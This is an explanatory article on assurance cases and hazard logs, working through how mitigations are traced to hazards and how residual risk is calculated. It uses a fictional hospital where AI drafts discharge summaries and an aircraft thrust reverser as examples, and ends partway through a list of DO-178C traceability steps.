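# Assurance cases that trace AI risk mitigations to identified hazards

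## What hazards, mitigations and assurance cases are

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. British nuclear operators, oil companies, railways and military suppliers have written safety cases for decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the practice is now spreading to artificial intelligence.

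Assurance cases address a weakness common in ordinary risk assessments, which often list risks and safeguards separately. Even if both lists are complete, a reader cannot tell from them which safeguard addresses which risk, whether any risk has no safeguard, or how much danger remains once every safeguard is working. A US federal audit found that none of 17 sector AI risk assessments fully linked mitigations to risks.

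### Hazards, risks and mitigations

A gas boiler in a rented flat illustrates the basic terms. *Harm* is injury or damage to people, property or the environment, such as a tenant's death from carbon monoxide poisoning. In AI policy, the word also covers damage to a person's rights or access to services, such as the wrongful loss of a welfare payment. A *hazard* is a condition or failure that can lead to harm, and it must be described specifically enough to analyse. "Gas" is too vague, but "a blocked flue sends exhaust fumes back into the flat" lets an engineer investigate what blocks flues, how often that happens and how to detect it. *Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity; poisoning from a blocked flue is unlikely but can be fatal.

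A *mitigation* is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Medical device standards call it a risk control. A yearly inspection of the flue makes poisoning less likely, and a carbon monoxide alarm gives the tenant time to leave. The tenant could still be poisoned if a bird nested in the flue after the inspection and the alarm's battery was flat. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the mitigations are in place, and an assessor can state it for one hazard or for the whole system.

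Suppose the landlord lists three dangers (fumes, a gas leak, scalding water) and two safeguards (a yearly inspection and an alarm). Matching each safeguard to the dangers it addresses reveals gaps that are easy to miss when the lists are separate.

| Hazard | Mitigations | Evidence that they work | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked flue sends fumes into the flat | Yearly flue inspection; carbon monoxide alarm | Engineer's report; dated alarm test | Blockage between inspections while the alarm is dead: very unlikely, possibly fatal |
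| Pipe joint leaks gas | Yearly leak test | Engineer's test result | Leak that starts between tests: unlikely, possibly fatal |
| Water reaches the bath tap hot enough to scald | None | None | Nobody has assessed it |

A carbon monoxide alarm does not detect leaking natural gas, so the leak has only one mitigation, although the two lists appeared to show two. The hot water has no mitigation. Each of the first two rows is a *trace*, a recorded link from a hazard to its mitigations, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The table is a very small *hazard log*, a record of each hazard's causes, mitigations, status and residual risk that is kept up to date.

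Real hazard logs have far more entries and need rules to keep them accurate. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a procedure for military equipment projects, recommends that a hazard stay "open" until staff confirm that all its mitigations are complete. If an entry turns out to be irrelevant, staff should close it and record why, rather than delete it. Every agreed control has an owner, such as the main contractor for a design change or the training authority for a topic in a maintenance course. For each hazard, the log must contain either a recommendation for further action or a record that the project has formally accepted the hazard. Reports drawn from the log must show which controls relate to which hazards and accidents, and must separate controls already in place from those only planned. One control, such as an inspection, may address several hazards, and one hazard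 may need several controls.

A record of this kind makes gaps easy to see. Weinstock (2011), in *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices*, reproduces part of the University of Pennsylvania's hazard analysis for a generic infusion pump, a machine that feeds drugs or nutrients into a patient's bloodstream at a programmed rate. The "Mitigated by" column lists the pump's drug library, a stored set of dose limits, for an overdose from too high a programmed flow rate, but it is blank for contamination from a spillage. The table is only an illustration, and the blank may not mean that a mitigation is missing, but a reviewer would know to ask how the contamination hazard is mitigated.

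### Claims, argument and evidence

A row in a hazard log records only that a hazard and a mitigation are linked. An assurance case gives reasons to believe that the mitigation is adequate, for example that one inspection a year is often enough or that a sleeping tenant will hear the alarm. It has three kinds of component. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the risk from a blocked flue is tolerable". *Evidence* is material that bears on the claim, such as test results, inspection reports, analyses and operating records. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

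Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, compare an assurance case to a criminal trial. A jury would doubt a prosecutor's argument that had no witnesses or fingerprints to support it, and would struggle to see what fingerprints had to do with the defendant if nobody explained them. Safety engineers have often faced the second problem, with thick binders of test results and little written explanation of why those tests are the right ones.

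The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, also calls for explicit assumptions and a justification for the choice of the top claim and the method of reasoning. Beyond that, there is no agreed format. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, prefers diagrams to plain text on the grounds that prose arguments can take many readings to decipher and that cross-references break up their flow.

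The same group maintains one of the main ways of drawing such diagrams, Goal Structuring Notation or GSN, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each part of an argument its own shape. For the boiler, the diagram would look like this:

- At the top, a rectangle holds the main claim, which GSN terms a goal: "The boiler is acceptably safe for the tenants of this flat."
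- Below it, a parallelogram holds the strategy, which is to argue over each identified hazard in turn. Beside the strategy, a context box points to the list of hazards, and an oval marked "A" states an assumption: "All credible hazards have been identified."
- Under the strategy hang three more rectangles, one for each hazard, each claiming that the risk from that hazard is tolerable.
- At the bottom are circles, which refer to evidence. The flue claim has two, for the inspection report and the alarm test, and the leak claim has one. The scalding claim has a small hollow diamond instead, the sign for a line of argument that the author has left undeveloped.

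Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to context and assumptions. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

The standard warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. However, the notation clearly shows which parts of an argument to question. In the boiler diagram, that part is the oval, which marks an assumption. The standard defines an assumption as a statement that the author intentionally leaves unsubstantiated. The boiler argument depends heavily on this one, because if the landlord has overlooked a fourth hazard, the boiler can still hurt someone even when every claim about the other three is true.

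Weinstock and Goodenough describe a harder case, in which the documentation looks complete but obscures the hazard. Infusion pumps have batteries so that patients can walk around, and an obvious hazard is that the battery runs out. A manufacturer might respond with a safety requirement that a pump on battery power must sound and display an alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Engineers can show that the pump complies by testing it thoroughly with new and worn batteries and under different electrical loads. But the tests don't establish whether 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to respond, or whether anyone will hear the alarm on a busy ward. A reviewer who sees only the requirement has little evidence of which hazard it was meant to address, and so no good way to judge whether it is adequate.

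Weinstock later drew the same problem in GSN, starting from the hazard. The claim near the top is that the battery hazard "has been adequately mitigated". It rests on a claim that the caregiver receives notice soon enough, but not too soon, and that claim rests in turn on three others:

- the alarm starts within the stated interval before the battery dies;
- people in the intended clinical setting can hear and identify it;
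- the interval leaves them time to act.

A context note explains that the upper limit is there because staff may ignore a warning that comes too early. This layout shows that the timing tests support only the first of the three claims, so a pump could pass all the tests and still run out of power while a patient is using it.

### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, which introduced licensing. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) dates the requirement for a safety case to that Act in its main text, but to the Act's 1965 successor in its summary table. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) includes the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works among the disasters that shaped the idea.

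The destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988 established the safety case in British regulation. An explosion in the gas compression module set off a series of fires, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report to the House of Commons in November 1990. He said that government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and had found deficiencies, some of which led to successful prosecutions (Hansard, 1990). But Cullen criticised the inspection system for putting too little emphasis on auditing how the operator, Occidental, managed safety, and he found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well.

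Until then, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), inspectors had enforced a single set of rigid regulations on all installations. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the principal one was that operators assess their own installations and present a safety case for each. The case would cover the operator's management system, its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge, escape and rescue. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations would mostly set goals and leave operators to show how they met them, although Wakeham expected some detailed rules to survive. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which became the offshore regulator.

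According to Sujan and colleagues' summary of Cullen's report, the main purpose of a safety case was to assure operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough, with meeting regulatory requirements second.

Other sectors followed. Britain's railways adopted safety cases in 1994, when privatisation was splitting one organisation into many and somebody had to establish that the parts would be safe together. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made them an essential part of buying equipment. Air traffic services use them for ground-based systems. Health care first adopted them for software, when the National Health Service began to require a "clinical safety case" from makers and operators of health IT products, based on principles from the defence standard. Sujan and colleagues found that industries adopted the method because spelling out the reasoning seemed sensible, not because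 anyone had measured its effect.

### Hazard logs, assurance cases and checklists

People often confuse hazard logs with assurance cases, partly because organisations file them together. NHS England, for example, asks suppliers of health software for both a hazard log and a clinical safety case report in its *Clinical Safety* requirements. The log records the hazards, the mitigations and the current state of each. The assurance case uses that record to persuade a sceptical reader that the mitigations are sufficient. Readers who have only the log must make that judgement themselves, and nothing prevents an assurance case written without a log from omitting an awkward hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a given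 stage of the project.

A compliance checklist records whether particular measures are present. It does not identify hazards or argue that the measures address them. A landlord can truthfully tick the boxes for a carbon monoxide alarm and a boiler inspection in the past twelve months on a checklist that never mentions scalding water. Checklists are quick and easy to enforce, and a good one is based on hazard analysis. But the people who wrote it analysed a typical boiler, and the person who fills it in does not see their reasoning and so cannot tell when it does not fit. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) makes a similar point about technical standards in general. Standards essentially specify the evidence a developer must produce, whereas an assurance case adds an explicit argument, which the developer can in principle fit to the circumstances of the particular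 system.

Regulators can require developers to trace mitigations to hazards without requiring a document called an assurance case. Aircraft certification is the clearest example. Regulators expect the developer to link safety requirements to the failures they guard against, but Sujan and colleagues point out that certification on the airborne side of civil aviation, which has an extremely low accident rate, does not require a safety case. British rules for major chemical sites require much the same content as a safety case, but call the document a "safety report". Medical device regulators also expect manufacturers to connect each risk control to a hazard, and the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that infusion pump makers submit an assurance case too.

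## How a mitigation is traced to a hazard and residual risk is worked out

The US Department of Defense sets out the whole procedure in *MIL-STD-882E*, its safety standard for military systems. A project team finds the hazards, rates the risk of each, lists possible mitigations, puts some of them in place and checks that they work. It then needs formal acceptance of the remaining risk before exposing anyone to it, and it keeps the record current for as long as the system is in use. Other industries use different forms and terms but follow broadly the same order.

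This example uses a fictional hospital where AI drafts discharge summaries, which are letters to a patient's family doctor about what happened in hospital and what to prescribe next. An automatic check compares each draft with the patient's record and alerts staff to any missing allergy. A clinician then reads and signs the draft. All figures for this hospital are invented and are only meant to show the arithmetic.

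### Defining the system and finding its hazards

The team first decides what counts as part of the system. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) recommends including the parts that the designers can control. Engineers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, but not the wind that might carry it to a city. The hospital's system includes the AI software, the patient record, the automatic check and the clinician who signs. The family doctor, who might not ask the patient about allergies, is outside it.

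Leveson and Thomas write each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses that could follow. For the hospital, one hazard is "a signed discharge summary omits a patient's drug allergy", which is linked to death or injury. "The check crashes" is one cause of this hazard rather than the hazard itself. Engineers have several methods for finding hazards and their causes, three of which are common.

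In **failure modes and effects analysis**, analysts first list the system's components, then work out how each could fail and what each failure would do to the whole system. The hospital's analysis might include the line "The allergy check stops running after a software update, so drafts reach clinicians unchecked."

**Fault tree analysis** runs in the opposite direction, as PTC's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains. Analysts put the unwanted event at the top and work down to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They look for minimal cut sets, which IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the top event. One of the hospital's cut sets has three members: the AI omits the allergy, the check misses the omission, and the clinician overlooks it. Another is a single point of failure because it has only one member, which is that nobody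 entered the allergy in the record. The AI then has nothing to copy, the check has nothing to compare, and the clinician reads the same incomplete record.

**STPA**, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from decisions and commands. Analysts diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask what would happen if it were missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. The method is meant to find accidents in which no component fails. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In the hospital, the software might copy a patient's record at eleven, and a nurse might add a new allergy at noon. The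 AI and the check would then both work as designed but use an outdated copy.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every cause the others found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops, so the claim needs independent support. Their examples do show how an analysis limited to broken parts can miss an accident.

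They also argue that software and people do not fail at random as a worn part does, which leaves little basis for giving either a probability of failure. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, by contrast, includes human and software errors among the faults in a tree. The disagreement matters to the hospital because its calculation needs a failure probability for both software and people. It can defend those probabilities as frequencies over many patients, but they may change whenever the mix of patients does.

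### Rating the risk and choosing mitigations

*MIL-STD-882E* has four categories of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and six levels of probability, from frequent to eliminated. A matrix converts each combination of severity and probability into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Under the standard, representative data on how often something happens is preferable, but teams without it may use verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur".

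Suppose that 20,000 of the hospital's summaries each year involve an allergy and that the AI omits it from 0.5% of them, or 100 a year. If 2% of uncorrected omissions harm a patient, the hospital can expect two harms a year without mitigation. An allergic reaction can kill, so the severity is catastrophic, and with harm expected every year, the initial risk is High.

Real figures of this kind are scarce and depend on what people count. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians assessed 356 AI-written clinic notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports that 18% of these notes had an omission, but only 5.3% had an error of any type that could have caused serious or imminent harm.

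The team then considers mitigations. *MIL-STD-882E* ranks them in decreasing order of effectiveness, and the hospital has an option at each level:

1. **Eliminate the hazard by design.** Ordinary software copies the allergy list straight from the record into every summary, so the AI never handles it.
2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** The AI fills in a form with a compulsory allergy line instead of writing free text.
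3. **Add an engineered safeguard.** The software blocks the signature if the summary and the record do not match.
4. **Add a warning.** An alert tells the clinician about the mismatch, and the clinician can dismiss it.
5. **Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment.** The hospital instructs clinicians to look for allergies before they sign.

Options lower on the list depend more on somebody noticing a problem and acting on it. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, the standard advises against relying on the last group alone. It also forbids teams to rate a hazard as "eliminated" because of training or warnings, however thorough.

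This hospital has chosen an alert and a clinician's review, the two weakest options. That may be reasonable if, for example, its old record system cannot export an allergy list. But the standard requires the hazard log to include the alternatives and the reduction in risk expected from each, so a reviewer should be able to find out why the hospital did not copy the list.

### Checking that each mitigation exists and works

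The standard requires a team to verify that every chosen mitigation is in place and to validate that it is effective. For example, an infusion pump alarm that sounds on time but that nobody on the ward hears would pass verification but fail validation.

The hospital could verify its automatic check by inspecting computer logs to confirm that the check ran on every summary last month. Staff could validate it by deleting the allergy from 1,000 test summaries and counting how many the check flags. If it flags 900, they have evidence for a catch rate of about 90%, but only for the version they tested and on summaries like the ones they used. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, says more generally that evidence for one configuration may not hold after a material change.

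A test with no failures is easy to over-interpret. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that it passes all *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the **rule of three**. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They wrote that after *n* cases without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence, provided that *n* is more than 30.

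To support a claim that something fails less than once in 1,000 trials, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,750 in total. Fifty perfect summaries would still be consistent with an omission rate of up to 6%, which for this hospital would mean 1,200 omissions a year rather than 100. The targets for the worst aircraft failures are so low that trials could never show that a system meets them.

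The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Allergies that staff delete neatly from test summaries may be easier to catch than those the AI omits when summarizing a long, confusing record.

### Combining mitigations

The check catches 90 of the hospital's 100 omissions, and for now assume that clinicians correct every summary it flags. The other ten reach a clinician with no alert. Suppose that clinicians catch 70% of omissions when tested without the check. If the ten are no harder for clinicians to spot than the rest, three get through. If they are harder, clinicians might catch only 40% of them, and six would get through.

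| | Failures are independent | Hard cases fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions in AI drafts each year | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the automatic check | 10 | 10 |
| Share of these that clinicians catch | 70% | 40% |
| Left in signed summaries | 3 | 6 |
| Expected harms a year, at 2% | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The residual risk is one harm in about 17 years if the failures are independent, and one in about eight if they are not. The hospital could not determine which figure is right by testing the check and the clinicians separately. Clinicians who caught 66 of the 90 easier omissions and four of the ten harder ones would still score 70% overall. The hospital has to test them on the omissions that the check misses, and ordinary use supplies only about ten of those a year. If clinicians caught four out of ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the hospital would need to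 collect or create many more hard cases.

Several studies suggest that human review is a weaker backstop than its standalone score implies:

- *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. When six physicians wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item. The study's explanation is that the items were of minor importance, but a doctor who would not have written something down is also unlikely to notice that it is missing.
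- Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors dealt with the errors inadequately.
- *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced readers it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures may not carry over to daily practice.

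Omissions are a particular problem because, as *For the record* observes, a reviewer has to recognise that something is absent.

Automatic mitigations can fail together too. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested AI note-taking products from two vendors on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The products carried 11 and 12 of the mistakes into the clinical notes. Using the second product to check the first would have helped little, because both relied on the same faulty interpretation. *SWE-052*, part of NASA's software engineering handbook, warns of a similar problem with redundant flight computers that run the same software.

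To allow for uncertainty in the individual figures, a cautious team might take the rule-of-three limit for each mitigation and multiply the limits together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level. Dependence between the mitigations has the opposite effect, so the product could be too high or too low. Testing the mitigations together on the same cases avoids both problems.

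### Looking for hazards that a mitigation creates

A mitigation can introduce hazards of its own, and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to look for them. For example, suppose the hospital's check flags the 90 real omissions a year but also wrongly flags 910 complete summaries. Clinicians then see 1,000 alerts a year, of which 91% are false.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians can get into the habit of dismissing alerts and miss the real ones, and that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. If the hospital's clinicians dismissed one in ten of the real alerts, nine more omissions would stay in signed summaries. The total would rise from 3 to 12, or from 6 to 15, and the expected harms would rise to 0.24 or 0.30 a year. The hospital should therefore enter "clinicians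 dismiss true alerts" in the log with its own mitigations, such as making the check more precise, and then recalculate the residual risk.

### Harms that do not fit the numbers

Expected harm is an average, so it can hide differences in harm between groups of patients. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients with allergies speak through an interpreter, and 40 of the 100 omissions happen to them. Their omission rate is 4%, compared with about 0.3% for everyone else. The hospital can measure this gap, but it can't determine from these figures how much inequality between patients is acceptable.

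Some harms are difficult to rate. The severity categories in *MIL-STD-882E* cover death, injury, illness, environmental damage and financial loss. Wrongly losing a welfare payment, with no explanation and no chance to object, does not fit any of them well. An assessor who rated this harm by the money involved would call it negligible. Lee and colleagues add that people often discuss AI harms before anyone has observed them, which makes it hard to judge severity or set an acceptable threshold.

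An organisation can instead define a scale in words, based for example on how many people a wrong decision affects, how long the effect lasts and whether an appeal can fully reverse it. The defence standard allows such tailored definitions with formal approval. But verbal ratings can't be multiplied, so nobody can calculate what remains of a "major" risk after two "moderately effective" mitigations. The assessor has to give reasons, and the person who accepts the risk has to judge them. A hazard such as "the system refuses a valid claim without giving reasons" can still have a named mitigation and evidence, such as the share of refusals that staff overturn on appeal.

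### Accepting or rejecting the residual risk

Under *MIL-STD-882E*, the proper authority must accept the risk before the system exposes people to it. When the risk is Serious or High, a user representative of equal rank to that authority must also formally agree. This prevents a project manager under deadline pressure from accepting a danger on behalf of the people who will face it.

The hospital's residual risk would probably still count as Serious. At 0.06 to 0.12 harms a year, the hospital can expect roughly one harm in a decade. That fits the standard's "remote" probability level, which covers harms that are unlikely but reasonable to expect across a fleet of equipment. For a harm that could be fatal, the matrix rates the risk Medium or higher unless the team eliminates the hazard.

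The medical director could accept the risk, perhaps after comparing it with the omission rate in summaries that doctors write unaided. The director could also reject it and send the team back to the list of mitigations, where copying the allergy list straight from the record is still the best option. Either way, the log should record the decision. If incident reports later show that the risk is higher than the team thought, somebody has to accept the revised figure.

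### Treating the trace as a graph

Safety engineers first drew assurance cases as trees, with each claim branching into smaller claims and evidence. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a shift towards graphs as systems become more complex. In a graph, any item can connect to any other. Tracing mitigations to hazards also requires this, because they do not match one to one.

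In such a graph, the points are hazards, mitigations, pieces of evidence and acceptance decisions, and the lines are the recorded links between them. A reviewer, or a simple computer program, can then search for four patterns:

| Pattern | Example from the hospital | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard with no mitigation and no acceptance | "Summary goes to the wrong family doctor" has no links | Nobody has dealt with the hazard |
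| A mitigation with no hazard | A filter cuts every summary to two pages, and no entry explains why | The filter is unnecessary, or the log lacks the hazard that prompted it |
| A mitigation with no evidence | Staff training on allergies has no attendance records or test results | Nobody knows whether the training happens or helps |
| One mitigation linked to many hazards | Clinician review covers missing allergies, wrong doses and mixed-up patients | One understaffed shift weakens the protection against all three |

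The last pattern shows where a single failure would do the most damage and where the evidence should be strongest, though it is not a mistake in itself.

Finding all these patterns requires links in both directions. A reviewer who follows links forward from the hazards will find every hazard without a mitigation but will miss the page filter, because no hazard leads to it. Working backward from the mitigations, the reviewer will find the filter but miss the hazard that nobody addressed. NASA requires two-way links between software requirements and hazards, and it calls items with no source "orphans". Its teams must discuss whether each orphan is necessary and, if so, add the missing source. The hospital should discuss its filter in the same way, since it might be removing allergies listed on the second page.

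Gaps are harder to see in longer chains. In car safety, each hazardous event needs a safety goal, each goal needs a functional requirement, and each functional requirement needs a technical requirement that engineers can build to. *SafetyLens* (2020) presents a tool for exploring these links. In one scenario, an analyst follows a chain in which every earlier link is present and finds that a functional requirement has no technical requirement beneath it, so the safety work is incomplete.

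These searches find missing links but cannot detect wrong ones. A line from "clinician review" to "missing allergy" looks the same whether clinicians catch 70% of omissions or 4%. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) makes a similar criticism of common templates for safety arguments, which state that hazards have been mitigated without showing clearly why and how. It recommends recording what triggers each hazard and how the mitigation interrupts that chain of causes. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes software that does this by modelling mitigations as barriers, either between the initiating event and the hazard or between the hazard and the harm. The hospital's check would be a barrier before the hazard. A pharmacist who asks about allergies before handing over a drug would be a barrier after it, and would help even when the allergy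 was never recorded.

Two-way links also reduce the work after a change. If the supplier replaces the AI model that writes the drafts, staff can follow the links from the old model to every test that used it, then to the mitigations those tests support, and then to the hazards whose residual risk is now in doubt. The 0.5% omission rate and the check's 90% catch rate came from the old model's drafts, so the hospital has to measure them again. It does not have to repeat the test of whether the alert appears on the clinician's screen.

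## How aircraft certification links safety requirements to failures

Airliner manufacturers have to link safety requirements to every failure that could endanger an aircraft, and a regulator checks these links before the aircraft can carry passengers. In the United States, the central requirement is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers almost every system on a large aircraft. Under this rule, the worse a failure's effect, the less likely the failure has to be, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

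The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave the section its present wording in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule, CS 25.1309, with the same severity classes and probability terms. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B, describes one way to comply, though manufacturers may use others if the FAA accepts them. It refers manufacturers to two standards from the engineering body SAE International: ARP4754 for developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 for assessing their safety. The current editions, ARP4754B and ARP4761A, date from December 2023.

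### Rating a failure by its effect

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's airflow forward to slow the aircraft after landing. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The following example uses a reverser on an invented airliner, with invented failure rates.

Engineers begin with a **functional hazard assessment**. They list each system's functions, then ask what would happen at each stage of flight if a function failed or occurred at the wrong time. Because they start early in the project, the assessment deals with functions rather than parts. A thrust reverser, for example, might fail to deploy on landing, deploy on one side only, or deploy in flight. Each of these is a *failure condition*, which means much the same in aviation as a hazard. Engineers then rate each one by its effect on the aircraft, the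 crew and everyone else.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10<sup>−9</sup> | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10<sup>−7</sup> | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload, possibly injuries | About 10<sup>−5</sup> | C |
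| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | About 10<sup>−3</sup>, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The last column shows how rigorously engineers must develop the software and electronics involved. Deployment in flight is catastrophic, so it must not happen more than about once in a billion flight hours, averaged over all aircraft of the type.

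British regulators derived that figure in their work on Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA's account. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they allowed 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour for accidents caused by systems. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour for each.

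The FAA has kept the 10<sup>−9</sup> figure because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records. It does not treat the figure as an accident-rate goal or as sufficient proof. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts its probability below 10<sup>−9</sup> does not satisfy the rule.

By the rule of three, confirming a rate of no more than one failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours of flight without a failure, or about 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of individual parts and use them to calculate how often the parts would fail in a dangerous combination.

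### Single failures and hidden failures

The invented reverser deploys only if a hydraulic valve opens and a mechanical lock releases. If opening the valve also released the lock, a failure of the valve alone could cause a catastrophe, and the design would break the rule even if the valve failed only once in a trillion hours. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would rule them out, but manufacturers may not use probability to argue that a failure qualifies.

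The FAA also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Suppose the valve and the lock both rely on one landing-gear sensor to detect whether the aircraft is on the ground. A fault in that sensor could defeat both, so they count as a single protection under the rule. The hospital's safety team could assume that its automatic check and its clinicians failed independently, but an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its protections do.

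Engineers look for shared weaknesses in three ways. A *zonal safety analysis* examines equipment installed close together, where a leak or a chafed cable could affect several systems. A *particular risk analysis* considers outside events such as bird strikes, burst tyres and lightning. A *common mode analysis* looks for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several supposedly independent parts.

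A broken lock is a different problem because it has no effect on its own and may go unnoticed for months. Suppose the valve opens by mistake once in a million flight hours, the lock breaks twice in a million hours, and mechanics test the lock every 500 hours. The chance that the lock is already broken when the valve opens is at most:

2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> × 500 = 10<sup>−3</sup>

The combined rate is then:

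10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour

This rate just meets the target. If mechanics tested the lock only every 5,000 hours, the rate could be ten times too high. The test interval is therefore itself a mitigation. If the safety assessment depends on such a test, the manufacturer has to list it among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks.

Under the 2024 rule, when two failures could together cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must first show that a more fault-tolerant design is impractical. For the reverser, it would have to explain why it could not fit a sensor that reports a broken lock. The numerical limits apply only after this step, and they include a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that the hidden failure is present.

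### Assurance levels for software and electronics

Failure rates are a poor measure of mistakes in a requirement or a computer program, because these mistakes are present in every aircraft of the type from its first flight. The FAA classes them as errors rather than failures. Engineers cannot find them all by testing a complex system, because it has too many possible states.

Manufacturers deal with errors through *development assurance*, a planned set of reviews, analyses and tests that becomes more demanding as the possible effect of an error gets worse. ARP4754B explains how engineers assign a level from A to E, first to each function and then to each item of software or electronics that performs it. Independence between items can lower the level they need. If two separately developed items would both have to contain errors to cause a catastrophe, engineers may develop one to level A and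 the other to level C or higher, or both to level B.

These decisions go into a preliminary system safety assessment, which turns the hazard into requirements for the people who will build the system. For the reverser, the requirements might include the following:

- No single failure may deploy the reverser in flight.
- The valve and the lock must use different landing-gear sensors.
- The control software must not command deployment in flight, and its developers must work to level A.

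### Tracing a requirement into code and tests

The software team then works to DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US aviation body RTCA. It has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. For 30 of the level A objectives, somebody other than the developer has to do the checking. Much of the work consists of creating a chain of links from the system requirement to the finished program:

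1. **System requirement:** The reverser must not deploy in flight.
2. **High-level software requirement:** The software commands deployment only when both main landing gear report weight on the wheels and the pilot has selected reverse thrust.
3. **Low-level requirement:** Fifty times a second, the program reads the three signals and sets the deployment command to "on" only if all three are true.
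4. **Source code:** A few lines carry out that instruction.
5. **Tests:** Engineers try the combinations of the three signals and check the command each time.

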